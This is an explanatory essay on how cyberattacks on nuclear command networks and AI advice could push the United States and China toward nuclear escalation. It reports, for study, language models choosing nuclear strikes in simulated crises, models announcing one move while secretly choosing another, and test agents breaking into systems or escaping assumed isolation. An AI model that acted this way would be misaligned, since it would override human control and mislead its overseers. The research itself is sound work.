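The possibility of losing control of an AI makes the commitment problem worse. Even if China believed American promises, the United States couldn't make promises on behalf of an AI it didn't control. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This would give a rival one less reason to attack without requiring either side to give up its lead. But it wouldn't reassure a government that feared a superintelligence fully obedient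 to Washington.

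## How could a cyberattack lead to the use of nuclear weapons?

A cyberattack could lead to nuclear use most directly through the networks that nuclear forces depend on, though sabotage of an AI project could also escalate. In a crisis over Taiwan, one government might find an intruder in such a network, take it for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons, and do something drastic to keep them usable. No known crisis has led to nuclear use this way, and the best experiment so far suggests that a frightened government would usually hold back. The experiment gives more reason to worry about the attacker, whose leaders may think that a successful hack has made the other side's weapons harmless.

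### Networks that serve both kinds of forces

The danger begins when conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, networks or bases, because an attack on one then also affects the other. This sharing is called entanglement. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that weaknesses in American, Chinese and Russian command systems raise the risk of a nuclear war that nobody intended.

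The clearest example is America's early-warning satellites. They would give notice of a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also detect conventional missiles heading for American forces abroad, so that local defenses can get ready. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines Russia attacking these satellites to get its conventional missiles past defenses in Europe. The attack would look to Washington like preparation for nuclear war. China would have a similar reason to attack the satellites in a war over Taiwan, to help its missiles reach Guam or an aircraft carrier.

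China could make the same mistake about an American cyberattack. Its DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American hackers tried to protect Guam by attacking the network that controls DF-26 units, officers in Beijing might see part of their nuclear force drop out of contact.

The United States could overreact even though nobody can destroy all its submarines. Acton describes a "misinterpreted warning", in which officials mistake an attack on a shared system for the start of a nuclear war. He also describes a "damage-limitation window". American plans for nuclear war include destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight, which requires good sensors and communications. If a conventional war were damaging these, officials might feel they had to act while the plans could still work.

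Some doubt that entanglement is so dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that the United States and other countries have attacked systems that could carry nuclear weapons without starting a nuclear war. Sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces can also deter attacks, because an attacker who can't separate the nuclear targets from the conventional ones may leave them all alone. This argument is reasonable for bombers and missiles, which an attacker can recognize, but weaker for computer networks, where the attacker may not know that a server also carries nuclear orders.

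### An intruder with unknown plans

Hackers need much the same access to copy data from a network as to wreck it. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a study of cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), after four years of work by American and Chinese teams. In one of its forewords, Thomas Carothers writes that officials who discover an intruder in a strategic network find it very hard to tell what the intruder wants, and may well assume the worst.

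Better forensic work would only partly help leaders tell spying from sabotage. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that finding out what a piece of malicious code does can take longer than leaders have to decide. Even if analysts prove that the code can only copy data, an attacker could use the same vulnerability to send in something more harmful until the analysts find and close it. Spies and saboteurs also leave similar traces, so discovering the code does little to show which one left it. Leaders therefore have to rely on what they already believed about the other side, which in a crisis is likely to be unfavorable.

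Both governments also have a defensive reason to break into each other's command networks. Each wants to know whether the other is getting ready to launch nuclear weapons, and a hacker inside the network may see preparations that a satellite would miss. But a government that discovers the intrusion could conclude that it is about to be attacked, even if the hackers only meant to confirm that no attack was coming.

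Malicious code can also spread to networks that the attackers didn't mean to hit. Attackers usually can't test a cyberweapon on its target, and they rarely know all the connections between networks. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed a program called NotPetya at Ukraine. It spread around the world, crippled the shipping company Maersk and even hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. If a program spread by accident from a supply network into a nuclear one, it would look deliberate to the people who found it.

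A government may blame a rival state for an intrusion by someone else. In February 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible airstrikes on Iraq, hackers got into Pentagon networks and officials suspected the Iraqi government. Investigators traced the break-ins to three teenagers, two in California and one in Israel.

Officials could mistake an ordinary malfunction for a cyberattack. In October 2010, an American base lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes because of a hardware fault. The United States was at peace with every nuclear power, and technicians could look for the fault calmly. If Chinese hackers had been attacking American networks that week, many officials would have suspected them. Acton adds that operators have a reason to suspect a cyberattack if they would otherwise be blamed for the breakdown.

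A false belief in a cyberattack could last much longer than a false warning of incoming missiles, which ends when the missiles don't arrive. A skillful attack might show no sign until a launch order failed, so an inspection that found nothing wouldn't rule one out. Acton concludes that a government could come to believe it was under attack simply because it knew its opponent was highly skilled.

There is a little evidence against this last step. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least 10 years of national security experience, and randomly varied what they knew about how much a rival great power used AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. But the games concerned AI across the rival's whole security establishment, and learning that a rival has good AI is different from losing contact with one of your own missile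 bases.

### From fear to a launch

A cyberattack alone probably couldn't disarm a nuclear power. Acton thinks the idea of a "kill switch" that permanently shuts down a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is fanciful, because the country probably has several systems and, given time, could find ways to launch without electronics. At best, an attacker would get a "pause button" that shuts down NC3 temporarily. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) also stresses that there are strong incentives to penetrate NC3 but that doing so remotely is difficult.

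A pause of a few hours could still be terrifying if bombers and missiles were already destroying launchers. The fear would therefore be greatest during a conventional war, and greater in China than in the United States. Acton cites two Chinese scholars, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found that Chinese analysts are acutely aware that hackers might get into China's NC3. Carothers adds that Washington and Beijing have never defined their relationship as one of mutual vulnerability, as Washington and Moscow have. Chinese officials may therefore assume that the United States will try to neutralize their arsenal if it thinks it can.

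The mildest response would be to scatter missile trucks and, in China's case, take warheads out of storage. These steps make the weapons safer from attack, but a country would also take them before launching. American commanders might urge the president to strike the trucks before losing track of them.

Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces can also let lower-ranking officers decide when to launch. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership. Delegation reduces the pressure to launch at once, because leaders know that somebody could still retaliate later. But an officer with launch authority might mistake a local communications failure for an attack, or order a launch without permission. The danger grows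 with the number of officers, and Acton notes that those who can issue a launch order without electronic communications are relatively junior and numerous. A government might also remove the electronic locks on its weapons for fear that hackers would use them to block a launch.

After his purge of the missile force, Xi Jinping would probably be reluctant to hand over this much power. He might find it easier to adopt launch on warning, which would keep the decision in Beijing.

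Deliberate nuclear use is the hardest step to believe, because if China fired first, it would break its declared policy and invite retaliation from a much larger arsenal. Acton thinks a state that feared being disarmed would be more likely to use a few weapons to frighten its opponent into backing down than to try to destroy the opponent's whole force. The United States faces a similar temptation. When Acton was writing in 2020, US policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

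### What 580 players did with a hole in a nuclear network

Historians have no large set of known cases for studying how governments behave when hackers threaten their nuclear forces. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) simulated such cases in a wargame for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They ran it between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges, a weapons laboratory and other places. Each team of about four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbor.

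The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a way of breaking into the neighbor's NC3 that would probably succeed and would stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. They told some teams that the neighbor had the same kind of access to their own NC3. Other teams were in both situations, or neither. Every team faced a mild crisis, and nearly all then faced a severe one in which the neighbor had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

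| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the mild crisis | Cyberattack on NC3 in the severe crisis | Nuclear attack in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 percent | 82 percent | 21 percent |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 percent | 92 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | Just over 30 percent of teams without an exploit | None |
| Neither | 28 percent | Just over 30 percent of teams without an exploit | None |

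None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most likely to if fear of losing the arsenal drove governments to strike first. Many of their players said that the vulnerability had made them more careful, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. All the nuclear attacks came from teams with an exploit. The percentages amount to about eight of the 50 such teams in the severe crisis, and none of the 47 others. If the exploit had made no difference, a split that uneven would come up about once in 270 tries. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is only two or three teams and could easily be luck.

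The exploit seems to have influenced players by making them confident. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Some teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Many players thought hacking NC3 was less likely to escalate the crisis because it was covert.

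Some of the vulnerable teams made a different mistake. They delegated launch authority, or proposed automating it, to get around the weakness in their network. One team told lower commanders, even in the mild crisis, to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own if the country was hit with nuclear weapons or lost the war.

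The game has important limits. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit much stronger than real ones are likely to be. Nobody played the neighbor, so no team saw how its cyberattack would look from the other side or had to deal with the response. Only about one player in six claimed nuclear expertise. Players learned from a card that the neighbor had access to their NC3, rather than finding an intruder and having to guess its purpose, so the game provides little evidence about the misunderstandings that worry Acton most.

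The study is still the best evidence available on how people react to a threatened nuclear network, and it gives reason to worry somewhat more about the attacker and less about the victim. Teams that could hack their rival's nuclear network, and had no vulnerability in their own, used nuclear weapons most often. A large AI lead would put a country in much the same position. Its hackers might tell the president that they could stop the rival from launching its missiles for a few hours. If the president believed them and ordered air strikes on the launchers, the victim would face a real attempt to disarm it and have much better reasons to be afraid.

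### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to force

Outside wargames, governments have tolerated a great deal of hacking. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* summarizes decades of research as finding that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an airstrike, and American hackers attacked Iranian military systems instead. In May 2019, Israel did bomb a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

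Part of the reason may be that people treat a cyberattack as a milder act even when it does the same harm. Briefing slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) describe a debate between those who think governments respond only to an attack's effects and those who think the means matter too. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), a survey experiment with the American public. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they judged it comparably harmful to other kinds of attack. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading. Public opinion affects what a president can do, but it is poor evidence of how a president would react to an intrusion into the missile warning system.

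Deniability also makes escalation less likely, and Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* adds that spies often prefer to keep their access to a network rather than lose it by attacking. The book argues that cyber operations rarely escalate, but it makes a significant exception for cases in which conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same digital systems, and especially for threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

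There is also no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, as the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes. Governments may have stayed calm after past cyberattacks because most of those attacks stole files or caused disruption that could be repaired. Their past reactions are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to the first serious attack on a nuclear command network.

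Some of the reasons for past restraint should still apply as AI advances. Leaders will still fear nuclear war and will still be able to ignore minor attacks. But spies may become less reluctant to risk losing their access to a network by using it in an attack if AI agents can find new ways in within hours.

### What AI changes

AI lets a government attempt far more intrusions at once, which gives the other side more chances to misread one. Suppose each intrusion during a crisis has a 1 percent chance of being found near nuclear systems and causing serious alarm. With five intrusions, the chance of at least one alarm is about 5 percent. With 100, it is 63 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because officials who find intruders every day may stop treating each one as an emergency. The Americans who found suspected Chinese hackers in the CIA and the FBI this year seem to have reacted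 fairly calmly.

Defenders' AI could add to the alarm at first. If a government used AI agents to search its networks at the start of a crisis, they might find code that the other side had planted years earlier. Analysts would have to show that the code was old, and even then their leaders might ask why it had been put there.

In the longer run, though, AI should help by improving analysis. One of Acton's main concerns is that nobody can work out quickly enough what a piece of code does. If AI cut this from a week to an hour, leaders could rule out some of their worst fears before deciding how to respond. AI could also help them find out sooner that a missile base has gone silent because of a broken circuit. But it couldn't reveal what the people who planted the code intended to do next.

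Automated defenses bring a new problem, because a defensive move can look like an attack. Imagine that an American agent is stealing shipping records from a Chinese military network. Chinese defensive software detects the theft and disconnects the network, along with a link that missile units also use. American analysts see the missile units go quiet, as they would expect just before a launch. The American software, having lost its access, activates other agents it had planted in reserve, and the Chinese software detects a second, wider attack. Each program has worked as designed, and no official on either side has made a decision. Nobody has reported such an exchange between governments, but each step is plausible with current technology.

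Whether such an exchange dies out depends on the average number of further responses each response provokes, *r*. If *r* is below 1, one initial move leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − *r*) moves, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the exchange tends to keep growing until somebody stops it. War on the Rocks similarly divides the influences on cyber conflict into dampeners that calm it and amplifiers that feed it. So far the dampeners have clearly been stronger. Automation doesn't have to raise *r*, and careful programming could lower it. But ten moves that used to take ten weeks might take ten minutes, leaving people much less chance to step in if the programmers got it wrong.

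Something similar has already happened in stock markets. On May 6, 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by hundreds of points within minutes, though prices recovered most of the loss soon afterward. A five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. The exchange could impose that pause on every trader, but no one has that power over the American and Chinese militaries.

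An agent might also enter a system its operators never intended it to, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A military agent ordered to find out where Chinese supply ships were going could use a stolen password to enter a system that also served missile units. Its operators might truthfully insist afterward that they had not ordered this. Physical separation would stop most agents, and the most sensitive nuclear networks are among the best protected anywhere. But people can be wrong about whether a system is isolated, as Anthropic's testers were when they thought their agents were cut off from the internet.

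### The Chinese ship

AI has already contributed to one near-confrontation between American and Chinese forces, though through faulty intelligence rather than a cyberattack. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026). Armed Americans prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

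Shortly before the operation, officials rechecked the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, and it had combined public information with classified intercepts to reach the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to format the result as an official intelligence report, which made it look like the documents commanders are used to trusting.

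CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Neither US Central Command nor the Pentagon immediately responded to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). "Almost started a war" may be too strong, since China might have answered a boarding with protests. The incident is more useful as evidence of how far a false finding can spread before anyone checks its source. A person had time to catch this error because a ship takes time to reach. A false report that China was attacking American warning satellites would leave much less time to check.

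### Making NC3 a worse target

Governments can make a cyberattack less likely to lead to nuclear use by changing their own networks, without waiting for an agreement on red lines. Schneider (2026) argues that the structure of a network strongly affects the risk. A highly centralized network is efficient, but it gives an attacker a reason to strike deliberately, because the loss of a few points would cripple the whole network. A complex network that handles both nuclear and conventional operations makes accidents and misunderstandings more likely.

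Spreading the work over many connected sites helps with the first problem, because an attacker who breaks into one site can't be confident of silencing the rest. In the wargame, confidence in the exploit was associated with the most aggressive plans. Separating nuclear from conventional systems helps with the second. The US Space Force, for example, plans to move nuclear communications from satellites that also serve conventional forces to new, dedicated ones. Separation also shows an enemy which satellites to hit in a nuclear war, but it seems worthwhile in most cases because an enemy who wanted to avoid nuclear systems would know where they were.

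Automated defenses also need limits. A government could let its software isolate and repair a network connected to its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) but require a person to approve anything that reaches into another country's systems. Its commanders would dislike this because it would slow their response to a real attack. The delay would be less dangerous if the government had a crude backup, such as couriers, landlines or radios that don't depend on the main network. Its leaders could then take a day to find out what the intruder was doing without worrying that they would lose the ability to retaliate.

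## Does AI advice make leaders more likely to escalate?

AI advice could push leaders toward escalation, but most of the evidence so far concerns the behavior of AI models rather than leaders. In simulated crises, language models threaten to use nuclear weapons fairly readily, and how often they go beyond threats depends heavily on the rules of the simulation. People in similar games have been wary of giving AI control. Other experiments suggest people trust machine advice too much when they are rushed or unsure.

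### How researchers put a model in a crisis

To test how a language model handles a crisis, a researcher describes one and gives the model the role of a country's leader or the leader's adviser. The model then picks an action, usually from a menu that ranges from concessions to nuclear war. In some tests it makes a single choice, while in others it plays many turns against another model, and the events of each turn are added to the description for the next. The researcher scores each action by how escalatory it is. The same model often answers the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run shows very little.

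Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. All of them escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. They agreed on a lot, but the models could be more aggressive. Those early models escalated suddenly and with no clear pattern. Newer ones forecast their opponent's moves, give coherent strategic reasons and adapt to the situation, but this hasn't made them reliably more peaceful.

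### Payne's 21 games

In the best-known test, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

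On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it would do. It then secretly chose one of 30 actions, and its choice didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory. A side that gained enough territory won the game. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, at which the side with more territory won.

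Payne also added accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating up to three steps further than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was a mistake.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. In 16 games, a side at least threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule turned into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly.

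| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Games in which it reached a strategic threat or higher | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins leave out the three games that models played against themselves.

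The 95 percent is a share of games, though some reports took it as the share of decisions in which models chose nuclear weapons. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the tactical threshold that were made before a game's final turn. Even if both sides had made another such choice on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 decisions, or one in nine. The 95 percent also counts two steps above the threshold that are only threats, so it may slightly overstate actual use.

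GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It reached the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Without a deadline, it also lost every game against the other models. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught it a restraint that gives way when defeat looks certain. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

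### How the models explained their moves

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, it ordered several strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the game's accident rule escalated them to all-out war.

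Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further in most of its moves once it was choosing among the nuclear options. It often threatened to destroy cities but never did, writing that a threat showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons". Gemini used its reputation for unpredictability, and threatened an opponent's population centers by writing "we either win together or perish together".

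These explanations may not show what caused the choices. Payne made the models assess the crisis before choosing, so they didn't write the assessments afterward to justify their choices, but a model can still write one thing and act on another. The threats also seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

### A larger test with milder results

A test from August 2026 found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by researchers at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. About half the scenarios were on escalation. The researchers put real countries in the leading role, varied the wording and asked each model every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation,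 a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The format probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. A model answering a single question has no opponent to beat and doesn't lose territory by holding back. A crisis that lasts many turns also gives it many more chances to escalate.

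The more worrying result is that the models often answered the same question differently. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked twice could get very different advice. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and was the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

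The models also chose a nuclear option more often for some countries than for others, in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, and the models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first when advising China. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic strike was possible raised DeepSeek's rate of choosing a nuclear option by eight percentage points and GPT-5.2's by four.

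### How much depends on the game

Under Payne's rules, the side that escalates more gains ground, and the scoring subtracts damaged forces but not dead civilians. Several of the scenarios also include warnings to the models that backing down would be disastrous. One warning is that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation".

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the objective given to AI players could determine whether a crisis led to nuclear use. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and first let the players set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times. Unlike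 Payne's players, theirs could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so the objective may not be the only reason their first results differ from his.

Small changes in wording can matter as much. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike always won, with no retaliation, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. Five models launched in most runs, whatever the situation or language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when its side was already winning. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93 percent, while telling it to do so in Japanese gave 37 percent.

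Training data may also bias models toward escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely end up in the training data.

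Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models produce data about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Nothing is at stake for a model, and Payne suggests that it may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. These are good reasons not to read the 95 percent figure as a forecast of war, but they are less reassuring about using models as advisers, because a real military staff would give the model an objective and real crises have deadlines. If a sentence in the instructions can change the advice from restraint to a nuclear strike, whoever writes the instructions has a lot of influence over that advice, perhaps without knowing it.

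### Would a leader listen?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that these tests study something that won't happen. It says political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to leave the most important decision of their lives to a machine, or to follow its advice against their own instincts, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give up control. Among more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's armed forces, none was for AI to make nuclear decisions. The article argues that arms racing, human miscalculation and weapons that leave leaders less time to think are more dangerous.

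The argument is convincing about launch authority but weaker about advice, because a leader can be influenced without deferring to anyone. The article notes that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If a staff officer uses a model to draft the first list of options, the model could affect the decision even if the president never sees the model's name. In spring 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship while acting on a chatbot's mistake that looked like an ordinary intelligence report.

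US Strategic Command has promised to keep a human in the loop for everything critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, according to Vox. But the journalist Joshua Keating asked on the Lawfare podcast what that means if the human gets all their information from AI.

A simple formula shows what researchers would need to know. Suppose that in a certain kind of crisis, a leader without AI would make a nuclear threat with probability *h*. A model recommends one with probability *a*, and the leader adopts the model's answer in a share *d* of cases. The chance of a threat becomes:

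*h* + *d* × (*a* − *h*)

If *h* is 5 percent, *a* is 20 percent and *d* is 30 percent, the advice nearly doubles the chance of a threat, to 9.5 percent. If the leader would have made a threat 25 percent of the time anyway, the same advice lowers the chance slightly, to 23.5 percent. Jensen and colleagues measured *a* for eight models, but they had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the advice would make leaders more or less aggressive. *d* is just as uncertain.

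### How people treat machine advice

Crisis games with human players suggest that *d* may be low, at least when the AI is new. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas put people from government, the military, industry and universities in a crisis over Taiwan and asked them how to use a new AI tool. About 300 people have played. Schneider told the Hoover Institution, which runs the games, that players generally don't trust the AI and hedge when they use it. Language models playing the same game also mostly chose to keep some human control.

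In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese officer in a Hoover game. The team could switch on a system that would coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the area and had been 95 percent accurate in tests. They switched it on but required a person to approve each shot. The system then malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew, which brought the two countries close to war. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, but requiring human approval protects people only if the system does not fire without it. The malfunction was part of the script, so it is not evidence of how likely one is.

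Experiments outside crisis games are less reassuring. In a 2016 study by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided 26 people through a building until a smoke alarm went off. All 26 followed it in the emergency, though half had just seen it perform badly as a guide. In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, people on a simulated drone mission saw each image for less than a second, then decided whether to fire on the target. When a robot disagreed with them at random, most changed their minds, and their decisions got worse.

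Neither experiment involved generals or presidents, and the participants knew little about the AI. Knowledge of AI does seem to affect how much people trust its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task and found that people with no experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew the most were less prone to this.

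Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects armed forces to go through similar stages. Early enthusiasm makes people overrate a new system and stop looking for its errors. Later they may trust it less than they should. Trained operators can also overrate a system. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Chatham House, 2025) notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with people in the loop. Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a Soviet satellite warning in 1983 partly because he knew the system was new and hadn't been tested much, and he might have trusted one that had been right for ten years.

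Some commanders already ask chatbots for help. Keating reports that the top American general in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions.

### Could AI calm a crisis?

AI could also give leaders better information and more reasons to wait. Sarah Kreps expects it to help governments predict how a rival will react. A model can also point out weaknesses in the intelligence it receives. In one of Payne's games, the scenario included a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that only striking first would save the country. Claude wrote that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it could start the war that a first strike was meant to prevent, and it opened by pulling its forces back. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn.

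AI may be most valuable for checking warnings of an attack. Suppose officers miss 10 percent of false alarms and AI software also misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. But if officers come to rely on the software and catch only a fifth of the false alarms it misses, 8 percent get through, and most of the benefit is lost. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train such software largely on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. It might therefore fail on the kind of unusual reading that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm.

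Governments may be more cautious with AI if they think their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz argues that a country confident it could retaliate has little reason to automate its response, while one that fears a disarming strike may accept more risk to save a few minutes. By that reasoning, China has more reason than the United States to rush into automation, though Xi Jinping's reluctance to share control makes this less likely.

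Military staffs could make AI advice safer with fairly little effort. They could ask several models the same question many times, with different wording, and show the leader how much the answers vary. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in only two runs out of five, its advice is a weak reason to make one. Before asking for military options, staffs could also ask for the strongest argument for waiting.

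## What have the United States and China agreed, and could they check it?

The United States and China have both put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also announced talks about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A broader understanding about keeping humans in military decisions rests only on what officials said after a meeting in November 2026. The two governments haven't agreed on what human control means, and neither can check whether the other keeps it. They could check other things, such as large data centers, but those have little to do with the events most likely to start a war by accident.

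### The written record and the spoken one

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted toward politics and trade. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the meeting "shambolic" in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026), saying the two sides arrived with different expectations.

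In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese news report. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that it was not a formal agreement. Each side had its own reasons for the policy, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. AI Frontiers similarly argues that the two leaders could easily rule out something they would never have considered. The statement therefore probably changed neither side's plans, though officials could build on its wording.

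Little followed for a year and a half. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) reports that they didn't discuss it in depth. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and the White House's written summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), endorses a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that China had promoted. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an official dialogue on AI.

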